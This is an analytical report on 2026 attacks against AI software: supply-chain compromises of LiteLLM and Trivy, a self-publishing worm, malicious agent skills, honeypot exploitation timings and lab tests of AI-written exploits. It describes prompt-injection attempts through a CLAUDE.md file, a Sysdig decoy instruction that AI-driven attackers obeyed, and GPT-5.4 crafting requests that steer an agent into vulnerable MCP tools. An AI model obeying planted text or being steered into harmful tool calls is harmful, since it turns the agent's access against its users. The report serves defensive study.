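Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch was testing an MCP plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor, when his laptop froze. The plugin depended on LiteLLM and had installed the compromised version 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes the freeze to a mistake by the attackers. Their startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. About 11,000 processes were running by the time McMahon forced a restart, which also interrupted the malware's attempt to install itself permanently.

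McMahon used Claude Code to investigate a frozen laptop, and the same conversation produced a malware analysis and a public warning. FutureSearch (2026) writes that AI tools have sped up both the creation and the detection of malware, but its timeline gives evidence only for detection.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the repository owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account. But 13 users reported the malware directly to PyPI, using its own report button.

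Three days later the attackers released malicious versions of telnyx. This time PyPI's software automatically quarantined the package after reports from trusted users. The quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. Both projects have since switched to short-lived publishing credentials.

### What became of the stolen keys

Google's group found that TeamPCP had used a program Google calls SANDCLOCK to steal AWS keys and GitHub tokens from build environments. TeamPCP then made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and data-theft extortion gangs. Google doesn't name the partners or describe the terms, so it is unclear whether TeamPCP sold the credentials outright or took a share of the ransoms.

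The FBI confirmed in a July advisory that some of the affected businesses had been extorted, according to *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). The wider campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). In August, Australian police charged two men over their alleged roles in the group, but a court has yet to decide whether they are guilty.

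The malware used against Trivy contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua acknowledges that someone else could have planted the name, but considers TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. TeamPCP was already known for attacking exposed cloud systems, including Ray dashboards. Google describes AI software as TeamPCP's target and doesn't mention the group using AI. The malware stole keys automatically once a package was installed, but the published accounts don't explain how the attackers sorted those keys or chose their next project.

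### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated steps, short-lived credentials and signed images. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used that pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a configuration file that the company had put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

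The attacker used it on 10 October. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests, and the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. It carried all the owner's rights and didn't trigger GitHub's extra login checks for sensitive actions. The attacker used the token to add workflows that collected secrets from internal repositories, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker was mainly looking for keys to AI model services.

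Next, the attacker tried to make the release process fetch LiteLLM from a different repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that someone with the owner's rights could have removed the rule anyway.

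LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release a little over an hour after it was published, shortly before 6 a.m. in California. The Docker images stayed up longest because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported the same day that the official image carried the malware too, although in March it had been the safe way to run LiteLLM. Signatures did not reveal the compromise because the official pipeline had signed the release.

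| Malicious release (2026) | Time available | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, 19 March | 3 h 20 min | Aqua Security |
| Trivy's main GitHub Action, 19–20 March | Almost 12 h | Aqua Security |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| telnyx, 27 March | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, 21 October | About 1 h 45 min | Wang |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on Docker, 21 October | About 2 h 40 min | Wang |

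*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

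As in March, the malware collected keys automatically, but Wang describes the break-in itself as a series of choices by an unidentified attacker and doesn't mention the attacker using AI. AI agents mattered in this incident because LiteLLM had given an experimental agent platform a credential far more powerful than it needed to open pull requests.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also reported a break-in that month. The company said attackers had entered an older system and affected 1.4% of the users of its online Console, where some people store keys for AI services. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) quotes a written statement from OpenCode's co-founder that the open-source program was not affected. OpenCode hasn't explained how the attackers got in, so the case isn't evidence of a weakness in the open-source code.

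### A worm that publishes itself

In March, the compromises of successive projects were days apart. A worm can shorten this interval because it selects and infects new victims automatically. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes TeamPCP's use of a worm called Shai-Hulud.

The loop begins when a developer or a build machine installs an infected package. The worm searches the machine for credentials that can publish software and uses them to log in to the registry. This usually works without a password or a second login step, because developers create publishing tokens so that programs can release software unattended. The worm then looks up which packages the account controls, adds itself to them and uploads the new versions. The loop starts again when someone installs one of them.

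A worm of this family, "Mini Shai-Hulud", reached AI developers on 11 May 2026. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). One of the PyPI packages was the official Python library for using models from Mistral, a French AI company. The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the library. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

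This kind of worm doesn't need AI because each step is a fixed procedure. The source code of Shai-Hulud's third version appeared online the same month, so people with no connection to TeamPCP may be behind later infections.

### Add-ons that inherit an agent's powers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer and can act there on the user's behalf. Users extend it with skills from a public marketplace. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages posing as OpenClaw skills. According to Google's group, the packages contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code and commands on the user's machine.

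Agent skills are often not confined the way phone apps are, which need the user's permission to read contacts or photos. The agent runs any script in a skill with the permissions the agent already has, and even if the skill contains only written instructions, the model may follow them using the tools it already has. A skill described as a spreadsheet formatter can therefore read the user's files, download more software or send data elsewhere if the agent can. The user gave the agent those powers for other work and may not realise that the skill shares them.

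Google's group considers malicious skills an opportunistic method that could appeal to many attackers because skills are easy to make and distribute. Once a user installed such a skill, the agent could carry out the harmful steps automatically. The group doesn't say how many people installed the malicious skills or whether AI helped write them. OpenClaw now screens skills before publication.

Add-ons from official publishers can carry malware too. On 30 October 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) described a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a registry of editor add-ons. Its 66 added lines ran before the genuine code and gave an attacker a way to log in to the developer's computer. The rest matched the normal version. The analysts had confirmed malware only in the Open VSX copy and didn't know how the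 attacker had published it.

### Planted text in a build pipeline

The February campaign also included an attempt to steer an AI assistant. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file in its repository called CLAUDE.md. When a build pipeline uses Claude Code to review pull requests, an outsider may be able to change this file through one. The assistant then receives the outsider's text in place of the maintainers' instructions.

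The hackerbot-claw account planted text to manipulate Claude in an attack on one project. Claude immediately recognised the manipulation, according to daily.dev, so the text did not control it. If a model was directing hackerbot-claw, this was an attempt by one AI system to manipulate another.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that such pipelines are safe, because the attack might have worked with different wording or another model. Wang, Hou and colleagues found hundreds of public workflows that they judged exploitable in this way.

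The attacker also tried to target developers through Trivy's editor extension. Stéphane Robert, who blogs about software operations, describes a tampered version containing prompts for AI agents on developers' own computers. A malicious extension can search a computer without an agent, but an agent may already have access to more accounts, and its activity is harder to distinguish from the developer's ordinary work.

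### What case reports leave out

Incident reports cover attacks that somebody noticed, often partly by luck. A programming mistake exposed the compromised March version of LiteLLM. In October, the attacker had owner access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days, which the company discovered only after the malicious release. An intruder who had copied keys and published nothing might have gone undetected.

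Failed attacks also leave few public traces. The hackerbot-claw campaign is an exception because its pull requests were public, but even there sources give different counts. Cohen confirmed code execution in three of six projects, whereas daily.dev reports five of seven.

Many of the investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. Socket's analysis of the October release appeared under a banner inviting victims of supply-chain attacks to call its sales team. This gives such firms a reason to choose dramatic cases and high estimates of the damage. Their technical findings can still be correct, and other companies can check them by examining the same package.

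The victims have the opposite incentive, and they control most of the internal logs. Aqua repeatedly stressed that its commercial products were unaffected, and according to Robert (2026), it took 13 days to publish a usefully detailed account. LiteLLM first said that the October attacker had taken a GitHub token from the logs of an exposed internal server (summarised in PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, 2026). Two days after the attack, it replaced this explanation with the account of the unrevoked master key and acknowledged that some of its earlier updates had been inaccurate.

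## What honeypots and exploitation records show about speed and frequency

Many of the break-ins in the incident reports were discovered by luck or through the attackers' own mistakes. A honeypot depends less on luck because its owner expects an attack and records everything. The records can show when an attack happened, even one that an ordinary victim might never notice.

### How a honeypot dates an attack

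Researchers usually start with a published advisory about a software flaw. They install the vulnerable version on rented cloud machines, add fake passwords and keys, and leave it open to the internet. This honeypot has no real users, so almost anyone who connects is probing it. The researchers then measure the time from the advisory to the first request that uses the flaw.

Most traffic to a decoy doesn't try to exploit its flaw. A port scan only shows that a machine answers, and a simple web request may only identify the software. An exploit attempt sends the specific request that triggers the flaw, often with a harmless command to test whether it runs. In the requests that follow, identical messages from several addresses suggest a program, while typing mistakes, pauses and wandering between folders suggest a person.

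The measured interval between an advisory and the first attack can be too long or too short. A decoy records only the attacks that reach it, so attackers may have hit another server earlier. A fix or notice may also have been public before the advisory, which would have given attackers more time than the interval suggests.

The four timings below all come from Sysdig, a cloud-security company that sells software for detecting intrusions. Sysdig chose which flaws to watch and which results to publish, and it had less reason to write about decoys that nobody attacked. The cases are good evidence of how fast attackers can move against AI software, but they don't establish a typical speed.

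### Langflow: 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 let visitors to a public Langflow workflow run their own Python code on the server. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig set up honeypots with several cloud providers within hours. The first exploitation attempt came at 16:04 the next day, 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory.

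Sysdig found no public exploit on GitHub at that point. Attackers did not need one, because the advisory named the vulnerable route and explained how code could be injected, and the attack took only a single web request.

The decoys were attacked from six addresses within 48 hours of the advisory. The same code came from four of them within a 35-minute span. It ran one harmless command and reported the result to an outside server. The requests were labeled as coming from Nuclei, an open-source scanner that checks machines against templates for known flaws. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately within a day. Sysdig thinks one operator was likely behind all four addresses.

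The other two addresses used custom scripts. One listed folders, read a file of user accounts and tried to download a program already stored on another server. The other copied the environment variables, then searched for databases and settings files and read the secrets in them.

Both addresses sent data to the same server, and one of them hosted the program that the other tried to download. Sysdig concludes that they, too, probably belonged to one operator, although two attackers could have shared a toolkit. The six addresses may therefore have belonged to only two operators.

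The scanner requests may have been benign, since security researchers also send harmless test commands to find vulnerable servers. That explanation is much less plausible for the custom scripts, which began arriving about an hour after the scanner. The copying of environment variables started at 20:55, almost 25 hours after the advisory, so "within about a day" is a safe description even if the scanner's owner meant no harm.

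Attackers may have had longer than a day to prepare, though. The researcher who found the flaw dates the advisory a day earlier than Sysdig does. Langflow's fix had also been public since 10 March, so anyone watching the code could have spotted the problem eight days before the first recorded attack. Sysdig's decoys did not exist yet, so they can't show whether anyone did.

### Marimo: under 10 hours, then eight seconds

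Marimo is an open-source notebook in which data scientists write Python and see the results next to the code. It includes a terminal for system commands. CVE-2026-39987 let anyone who could connect to an affected server open that terminal without logging in. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) puts the advisory at 21:50 UTC on 8 April and the first attack at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later.

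In the first 12 hours, 125 addresses scanned or probed the decoys without exploiting the flaw, and one other address exploited it. In a first connection lasting nine seconds, that attacker ran a short script that printed a marker before and after a test command. Two minutes later the attacker returned, apparently typing by hand, and moved between folders and mistyped a network command.

After a six-minute pause, the attacker spent less than three minutes reading a file of fake Amazon cloud keys and looking for SSH keys. More than an hour later, the attacker returned, repeated the test and reread the file. Sysdig thinks this was a person working through a list of targets. One intrusion can combine scripted and manual work, so a whole attack can't always be labeled as one or the other.

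Sysdig argues that the attack's speed implies attackers use AI to read advisories and write exploits. Its own description of the flaw weakens that argument, because an attacker only had to open a connection to the terminal. That required almost no code, and a person who had read the advisory could probably have done it in minutes.

A later attack on the same flaw shows more clearly that speed doesn't prove the use of AI. In September 2026, Sysdig described an operator who got from a Marimo notebook to a bastion host, a server through which administrators reach a private network, in eight seconds. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the operator opened a new connection at 18:57:22, retrieved a stolen Amazon key four seconds later, and logged in to the bastion host at 18:57:30.

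Those eight seconds cover only the final run. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the operator had already spent about four hours writing and debugging the tools. Eight scripts were stored on the machine, so one command could start the finished chain. The session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands.

Sysdig had also set a trap for AI agents, using prompt injection as a defence. A file on the machine contained an instruction for any model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Mascellino reports that every AI-driven operator Sysdig had profiled against this flaw repeated the marker, while this operator opened the file twice and never repeated it.

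That is good evidence that no AI agent was running the session, though a better-protected agent might have ignored the instruction. It is weaker evidence that no model helped with the scripts, because the operator could have asked a chatbot on another computer without the model seeing the file. Still, Sysdig saw the operator debug the scripts during the session and found no sign of a model at any stage.

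### LMDeploy and LiteLLM: when to start the clock

LMDeploy, an inference engine like vLLM, had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the feature that downloads images for a model to examine. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that an attacker targeted a decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the advisory to its main database.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking first for cloud credentials and then for databases and administrative services on the machine. The requests alternated between two models, and Sysdig suggests the attacker expected that one might refuse. Sysdig also takes three requests within 36 seconds as a sign of a script, but they were more than 15 seconds apart, so a person could have sent them.

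Attackers took longer to target LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's main database (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings.

One query used the wrong capitalisation for a table name, and the attacker then tried the correct form. Clark thinks the attacker either had read LiteLLM's public database design or had help from a language model. A second address later repeated the set of queries within 25 seconds, which looks like automation. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key, and Clark does not claim a confirmed compromise.

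Both measurements start when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, which feeds the automatic alerts that many developers receive. The maintainers of LMDeploy and LiteLLM had published their advisories on their own project pages days earlier. Sysdig doesn't count those earlier advisories because they are hard to search and readers have to monitor each project separately. Starting from the database is a reasonable way to measure how much warning most users get, but it is less suitable for measuring how quickly an attacker can write an exploit, because attackers can monitor project pages too.

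In the table, the dates on which the US agency CISA listed the flaws as exploited come from Expel and, for Marimo, from GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026).

| Software | From GitHub advisory to first recorded attack | From the project's own earlier notice | CISA listing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 19 h 59 min | Unclear | 25 March, 7 days after the attack |
| Marimo | 9 h 41 min | No separate date | 23 April, 14 days after the attack |
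| LMDeploy | 12 h 31 min | 3 days 12 h | Not listed when Sysdig reported |
| LiteLLM | 36 h 7 min | 5 days 7 h | 8 May, 12 days after the attempt |

These early attacks were fast, but there were few of them. Sysdig attributes the LiteLLM attempts to one operator, and only one address exploited each of the LMDeploy and Marimo flaws. Sysdig doesn't say how many decoys it ran, so its figures can't show how likely a particular server is to be attacked on the first day. They also don't show how many attackers arrived after exploits became public.

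### How many AI flaws attackers use

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws for which the agency has evidence of real attacks, along with deadlines by which US federal agencies must deal with them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

The 4.2% that Expel reported in August 2026 would be about 53 of its 1,250 AI-related CVEs, but its tables list only 33, or 2.6%. All 33 are in ten products, which have 770 CVEs between them according to the main table. Since 33 is 4.3% of 770, Expel may have used that smaller total.

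Some of Expel's product counts are also inconsistent. It lists 82 CVEs for LangChain in its main table but 55 in the text, and 102 for OpenClaw in the table but 96 in the text. For LiteLLM, it lists 35 in the table but writes in the text that it is tracking eight, with 40 available. These differences hardly change the overall percentage, but they make the comparison between products even less reliable.

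Expel's broad definition of evidence matters more, because it includes demonstrations and forecasts. For one flaw in Claude Code, for example, the evidence shown is a demonstration on GitHub, and the EPSS score is 23%. A demonstration makes an attack easier, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried one out.

KEV gives a stricter count. Expel found eleven AI-related entries out of 1,250, or about 0.9%. Six are Langflow flaws, two are LiteLLM flaws, and the other three concern Ray, MLflow and the Trivy compromise. The Trivy entry covers malicious code that attackers inserted rather than a programming mistake.

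Marimo is missing from Expel's list of eleven, although CISA had added it to KEV in April. KEV is also incomplete, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone notices an attack. The LMDeploy flaw, for example, was not in KEV when Sysdig reported the attack on its decoy. The 0.9% and 4.2% figures reflect a strict and a generous definition of exploitation, and the true share could lie outside that range.

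A flaw's EPSS score doesn't always match its KEV status. Langflow's public-workflow flaw scored 99.84% and was in KEV. Another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, was also in KEV but scored only 17.35%. That is still a serious risk for a single month, especially for a flaw that attackers have already used. Flowise's CVE-2025-59528 scored just over 90% but wasn't among Expel's eleven KEV entries.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that, in a review of the first half of 2026 by the security company VulnCheck, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Most of the flaws found with AI may have nothing to do with AI software, but the overall rate of around 1% is close to the KEV-based figure for AI products. There is no clear sign that a published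 flaw in AI software is more likely to be attacked than one in other software.

The share of CVEs that attackers exploit could fall even if attacks become more common, because researchers are finding flaws so quickly. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing, but only 126 of these had become published CVEs when VulnCheck counted. The exploited share will drop if many of the rest become CVEs and attackers ignore most of them.

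### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers all kinds of software. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

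*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages. Subtracting the zero-days from the total leaves the n-days.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 average | January–August 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (calculated) | About 2.5 | About 7 |

N-days almost tripled and accounted for most of the growth, as Google says. Zero-days still made up about six in ten of the exploited flaws. August had 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average, but it is too early to tell whether that was a spike or the start of a rise.

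Google's count includes only a small fraction of published flaws. Greig cites a CISA figure of more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, so Google's 141 exploited flaws would be about 0.2% of that total. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the exploited flaws may have been published in earlier years. VulnCheck's overall rate is about six times higher, which suggests the two organisations have different standards or see different attacks.

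Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and turn the differences into exploits. Greig writes that the researchers "found" hackers getting better at this, but quotes them saying only that "it is possible". Counts of exploited flaws can't show whether attackers are using AI this way, because they don't record how the exploits were written. The growing number of new disclosures could also lead to more n-day attacks by giving attackers more advisories to work from.

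The evidence that AI is changing which flaws people find is stronger. Google judged that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered could lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems, so AI isn't necessarily better at finding dangerous flaws.

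One of these discoveries was a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, found by an autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI. Within four days of disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were too. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the attackers also used AI.

Google also counted more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Mascellino. Of these, 782 were in orchestration frameworks and 212 were in inference and serving software. Only a handful were confirmed to have been exploited. Google had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure, which fits the Langflow, Marimo, LMDeploy and LiteLLM cases, where the first recorded attack came after an advisory.

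Ray's missing login is harder to classify. Attackers exploited this gap before Ray offered a login option, so it resembles a zero-day, but the weakness was already public. Google's statement also covers only attacks that Google could see.

### How an average time-to-exploit becomes negative

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days, much faster than Sysdig's cases suggest. Czarniak (2026) explains in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that this means attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. In 2018, Google measured an average of 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

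The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be negative because each zero-day, a flaw exploited before its patch, counts as a negative number. Suppose investigators find ten exploited flaws. Attackers first used six of them 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days after the patch, and the other four 5, 10, 25 and 50 days before it. The total is 20 minus 90, or minus 70, so the mean is minus seven days.

In this invented example, most attacks began after the patch, and the median is plus one day. The mean is minus seven days largely because attackers used one flaw for 50 days before its patch. Without that flaw, the mean would be about minus two. The mean therefore doesn't show that a typical flaw comes under attack a week before its patch, and it leaves out the many flaws that attackers never use.

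The real sample probably contains a larger share of zero-days than the example. In Google's count for 2025, about three-quarters of exploited flaws were zero-days. Mandiant (2026) draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 and links the low mean to spies who attack network equipment such as routers and VPNs. An AI company may well own such equipment, but the mean of minus seven is a poor estimate for its AI software, where Google has yet to see a zero-day attack.

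The date a flaw was first exploited can also make its patch look less useful than it was. Help Net Security describes a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day and three more exploited after the patch came out. Its time-to-exploit is negative because the first attacks came before the patch, but an owner who patched promptly could still have kept out the later groups.

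Other long-term figures are difficult to compare with Mandiant's. Sysdig cites a median time-to-exploit of 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024, from Zero Day Clock, a project covering more than 83,000 CVEs. Google's average for 2018 was 63 days. The two projects must be counting different flaws or different events. Using a median instead of a mean is unlikely to explain the gap, because a few very slow cases normally push a mean above the median.

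When a project groups flaws by year of publication, the time from publication to first attack can also look too short for recent years, because the slowest cases haven't been recorded yet. A flaw published in 2018 has had eight years for a late first attack to be recorded, while one published in 2024 has had only two. Attacks may still be getting faster, but the size of the change is uncertain.

### Why a low percentage and a short deadline are compatible

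Expel's percentage is the share of published flaws with evidence of exploitation, while Sysdig's hours are the time before the first recorded attack on a few flaws that attackers used. A company needs both figures to decide how urgently to act.

Suppose a company's AI software has 500 published flaws in a year. At Expel's generous rate of 4.2%, 21 of them would have evidence of exploitation, and at the KEV-based rate of 0.9%, four or five would. Assume the higher figure, and that attackers can reach the company's servers and start using each of the 21 flaws one day after its advisory.

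Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install patches at about 20 days. A company that patched every flaw at that pace would remain exposed to each of the 21 attacked flaws for about 19 days after attacks began. Patching the other 479 flaws faster would not have prevented any of these attacks.

If the company could fix only 50 flaws within a day and chose them at random, it would expect to fix about two of the 21. If it instead chose 50 flaws that strangers could reach without a login, it might fix 15 of the 21. The 15 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how well this rule works for AI software, but the example shows why the order of patching can matter more than the average speed.

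### What to patch first

For all four flaws in Sysdig's reports, an outsider could reach the vulnerable function over the network without an account and could work out the attack from the advisory. The affected machines were also likely to hold valuable keys. A flaw with all these features deserves attention the same day, even if nobody has reported an attack. A flaw on a private server that requires an administrator's login can usually wait longer, whatever its severity score.

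A project's low popularity is a poor reason to delay patching it. Marimo and LMDeploy were attacked sooner after their advisories than Langflow was, although Marimo had about 20,000 GitHub stars and LMDeploy fewer than 8,000, compared with more than 145,000 for Langflow. Three cases are too few to show that attackers prefer small projects, but in these cases being less well known didn't reliably protect a project.

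A KEV entry is a strong reason to patch because it means CISA has evidence of attacks, but it comes too late to be the first warning. CISA added the Langflow, LiteLLM and Marimo flaws 7 to 14 days after Sysdig recorded the first attempts. For Marimo, Mascellino gives a federal deadline of 7 May, four weeks after the first attack. EPSS can help rank flaws that are not in KEV, but a low score shouldn't override a confirmed attack.

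Companies can gain time by following the security pages of the projects they depend on most. LiteLLM users who read the project's advisory had more than five days before the first recorded attempt, while those who relied on GitHub's main database had a day and a half. Alerts based on CVE numbers can come even later. Marimo's flaw had no CVE number when Sysdig reported the first attack, so a tool that searched only for CVEs would have missed it.

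A company that can't update immediately can often disable the vulnerable part or restrict who can reach it. Sysdig recommended this for public workflows in Langflow, the terminal in Marimo and the image models in LMDeploy. A company that patches after attacks have begun also needs to check for an intrusion and replace any keys the server held, because an update doesn't cancel keys an attacker has already copied.

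Update schedules need to include older flaws too. The Ray flaw that attackers could reach through a developer's browser has had a public record since 2025, but CISA didn't add it to KEV until August 2026. A company that had put off the update because nobody seemed to be attacking the flaw would then have had to prioritize it.

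## What laboratory tests show about AI-written exploits

*FORGE* (2026) reports that in 2024 a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 published flaws from their descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Laboratory tests like these show whether a model could have written an exploit and roughly what it would have cost, but they can't establish whether AI wrote the one used in a particular attack. Honeypots can date an attack, but they rarely reveal whether AI wrote the exploit.

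### How a test works

Researchers usually choose a known flaw and rebuild the vulnerable version of the software in a sealed environment. They give an AI agent ordinary programming tools and information about the flaw, such as the advisory, the patch or an input that crashes the program. The agent writes code, runs it against the rebuilt software, reads the result and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or money.

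A program then checks the result, so the researchers don't have to rely on the agent's own report. In many tests, the environment contains a secret string, called a flag, that the agent can read only by breaking in. A weaker check runs the agent's input on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the software. If only the vulnerable version crashes, the agent has reached the flaw. A crash may let an attacker stop a service, but it doesn't let the attacker run code.

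An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is checked. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested three agents on compiled programs without source code. The agents reached the flaw in most tasks, but their rates for breaking in and retrieving the flag were 64 to 79 percentage points lower.

Reproducing a published flaw is also cheap. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One configuration succeeded on 47 flaws and another on 56. The average cost was $4 to $5 per case, including failures, and the average time was 19 to 34 minutes.

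### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Google Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw. It then had two hours to write an exploit that ran code without permission.

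Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. Successful runs by the two leading models averaged 50 to 55 minutes.

A run counted as a success only if the agent had used the assigned flaw. A second AI agent judged this from a record of the run. In a check of 58 runs, one of the two judges agreed with human reviewers on all 58 and the other on 56. The rule excluded 90 of the 210 flags GPT-5.5 captured, because it had reached them through some other weakness. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is, but any of them would have been useful to an attacker.

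The researchers ran the main test with standard defences turned off, including one that randomises where a program's parts sit in memory. When they turned these defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had succeeded on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120.

Most of these flaws are mistakes in handling memory, which are hard to exploit because the attacker has to predict exactly how a running program arranges its data. The flaws that Shifat and colleagues found most often in AI packages, such as command injection, usually don't require this. For example, an attacker could exploit Langflow's public-workflow flaw with a single web request. ExploitGym therefore probably understates how well the same models would do against a typical AI library.

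### Flaws in web applications and packages

*FORGE* summarises several other tests on software closer to that in an AI deployment. CVE-GENIE, which rebuilds vulnerable projects and attacks them, reproduced 51% of 841 CVEs across 22 programming languages. PoCGen succeeded on 77% of a selected set of flaws in npm packages, helped by a program that traces how data moves through the code. The best result on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, was only 13%.

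These systems used different models and had different amounts of help, so the percentages don't show that npm packages are six times easier to attack than web applications. Many of CVE-GENIE's failures also had little to do with the difficulty of the exploit. Of roughly 410 failures, 110 happened because the system couldn't set up the software, 198 because it ran out of time or money, and 52 because of other technical errors. An attacker may not need to set up the software if the target is already running.

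BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports a test that gives agents far less help, with no source code and no hints. BB Arena based the test's 100 private web applications on its own security research. A solution counts only if the agent completes all four stages, from the first break to the full attack. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solutions, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Hy4 Flash was the cheapest per solution, at $1.24 for each of the nine it found. The vulnerabilities are not published CVEs, and agents can't have seen the answers in training, although BB Arena also offers such applications for training AI models.

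### AI-written attacks on MCP servers

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, tested connectors by gathering 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers and analysing the code for paths from a tool's inputs to a dangerous operation: running a system command, fetching a web address or opening a file. Their system then started a copy of the server and connected an AI agent to it. GPT-5.4 wrote plain-language requests meant to make that agent call the vulnerable tool with a harmful input. Sensors in the server recorded how far each request got, and the model used these recordings to revise its next attempt.

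The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the researchers wrote their paper. That is about one flaw for every 376 repositories, a much lower rate than the 2.7% of servers that Li and Gao flagged. The two rates aren't equivalent, because Li and Gao included suspected flaws that nobody had triggered, while VIPER-MCP counted only new flaws for which a request had produced a visible harmful effect.

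The process averaged about 15 minutes per server in a sample of 500. At that pace, one machine would need more than 400 days to process the whole collection, but running many machines in parallel would shorten this.

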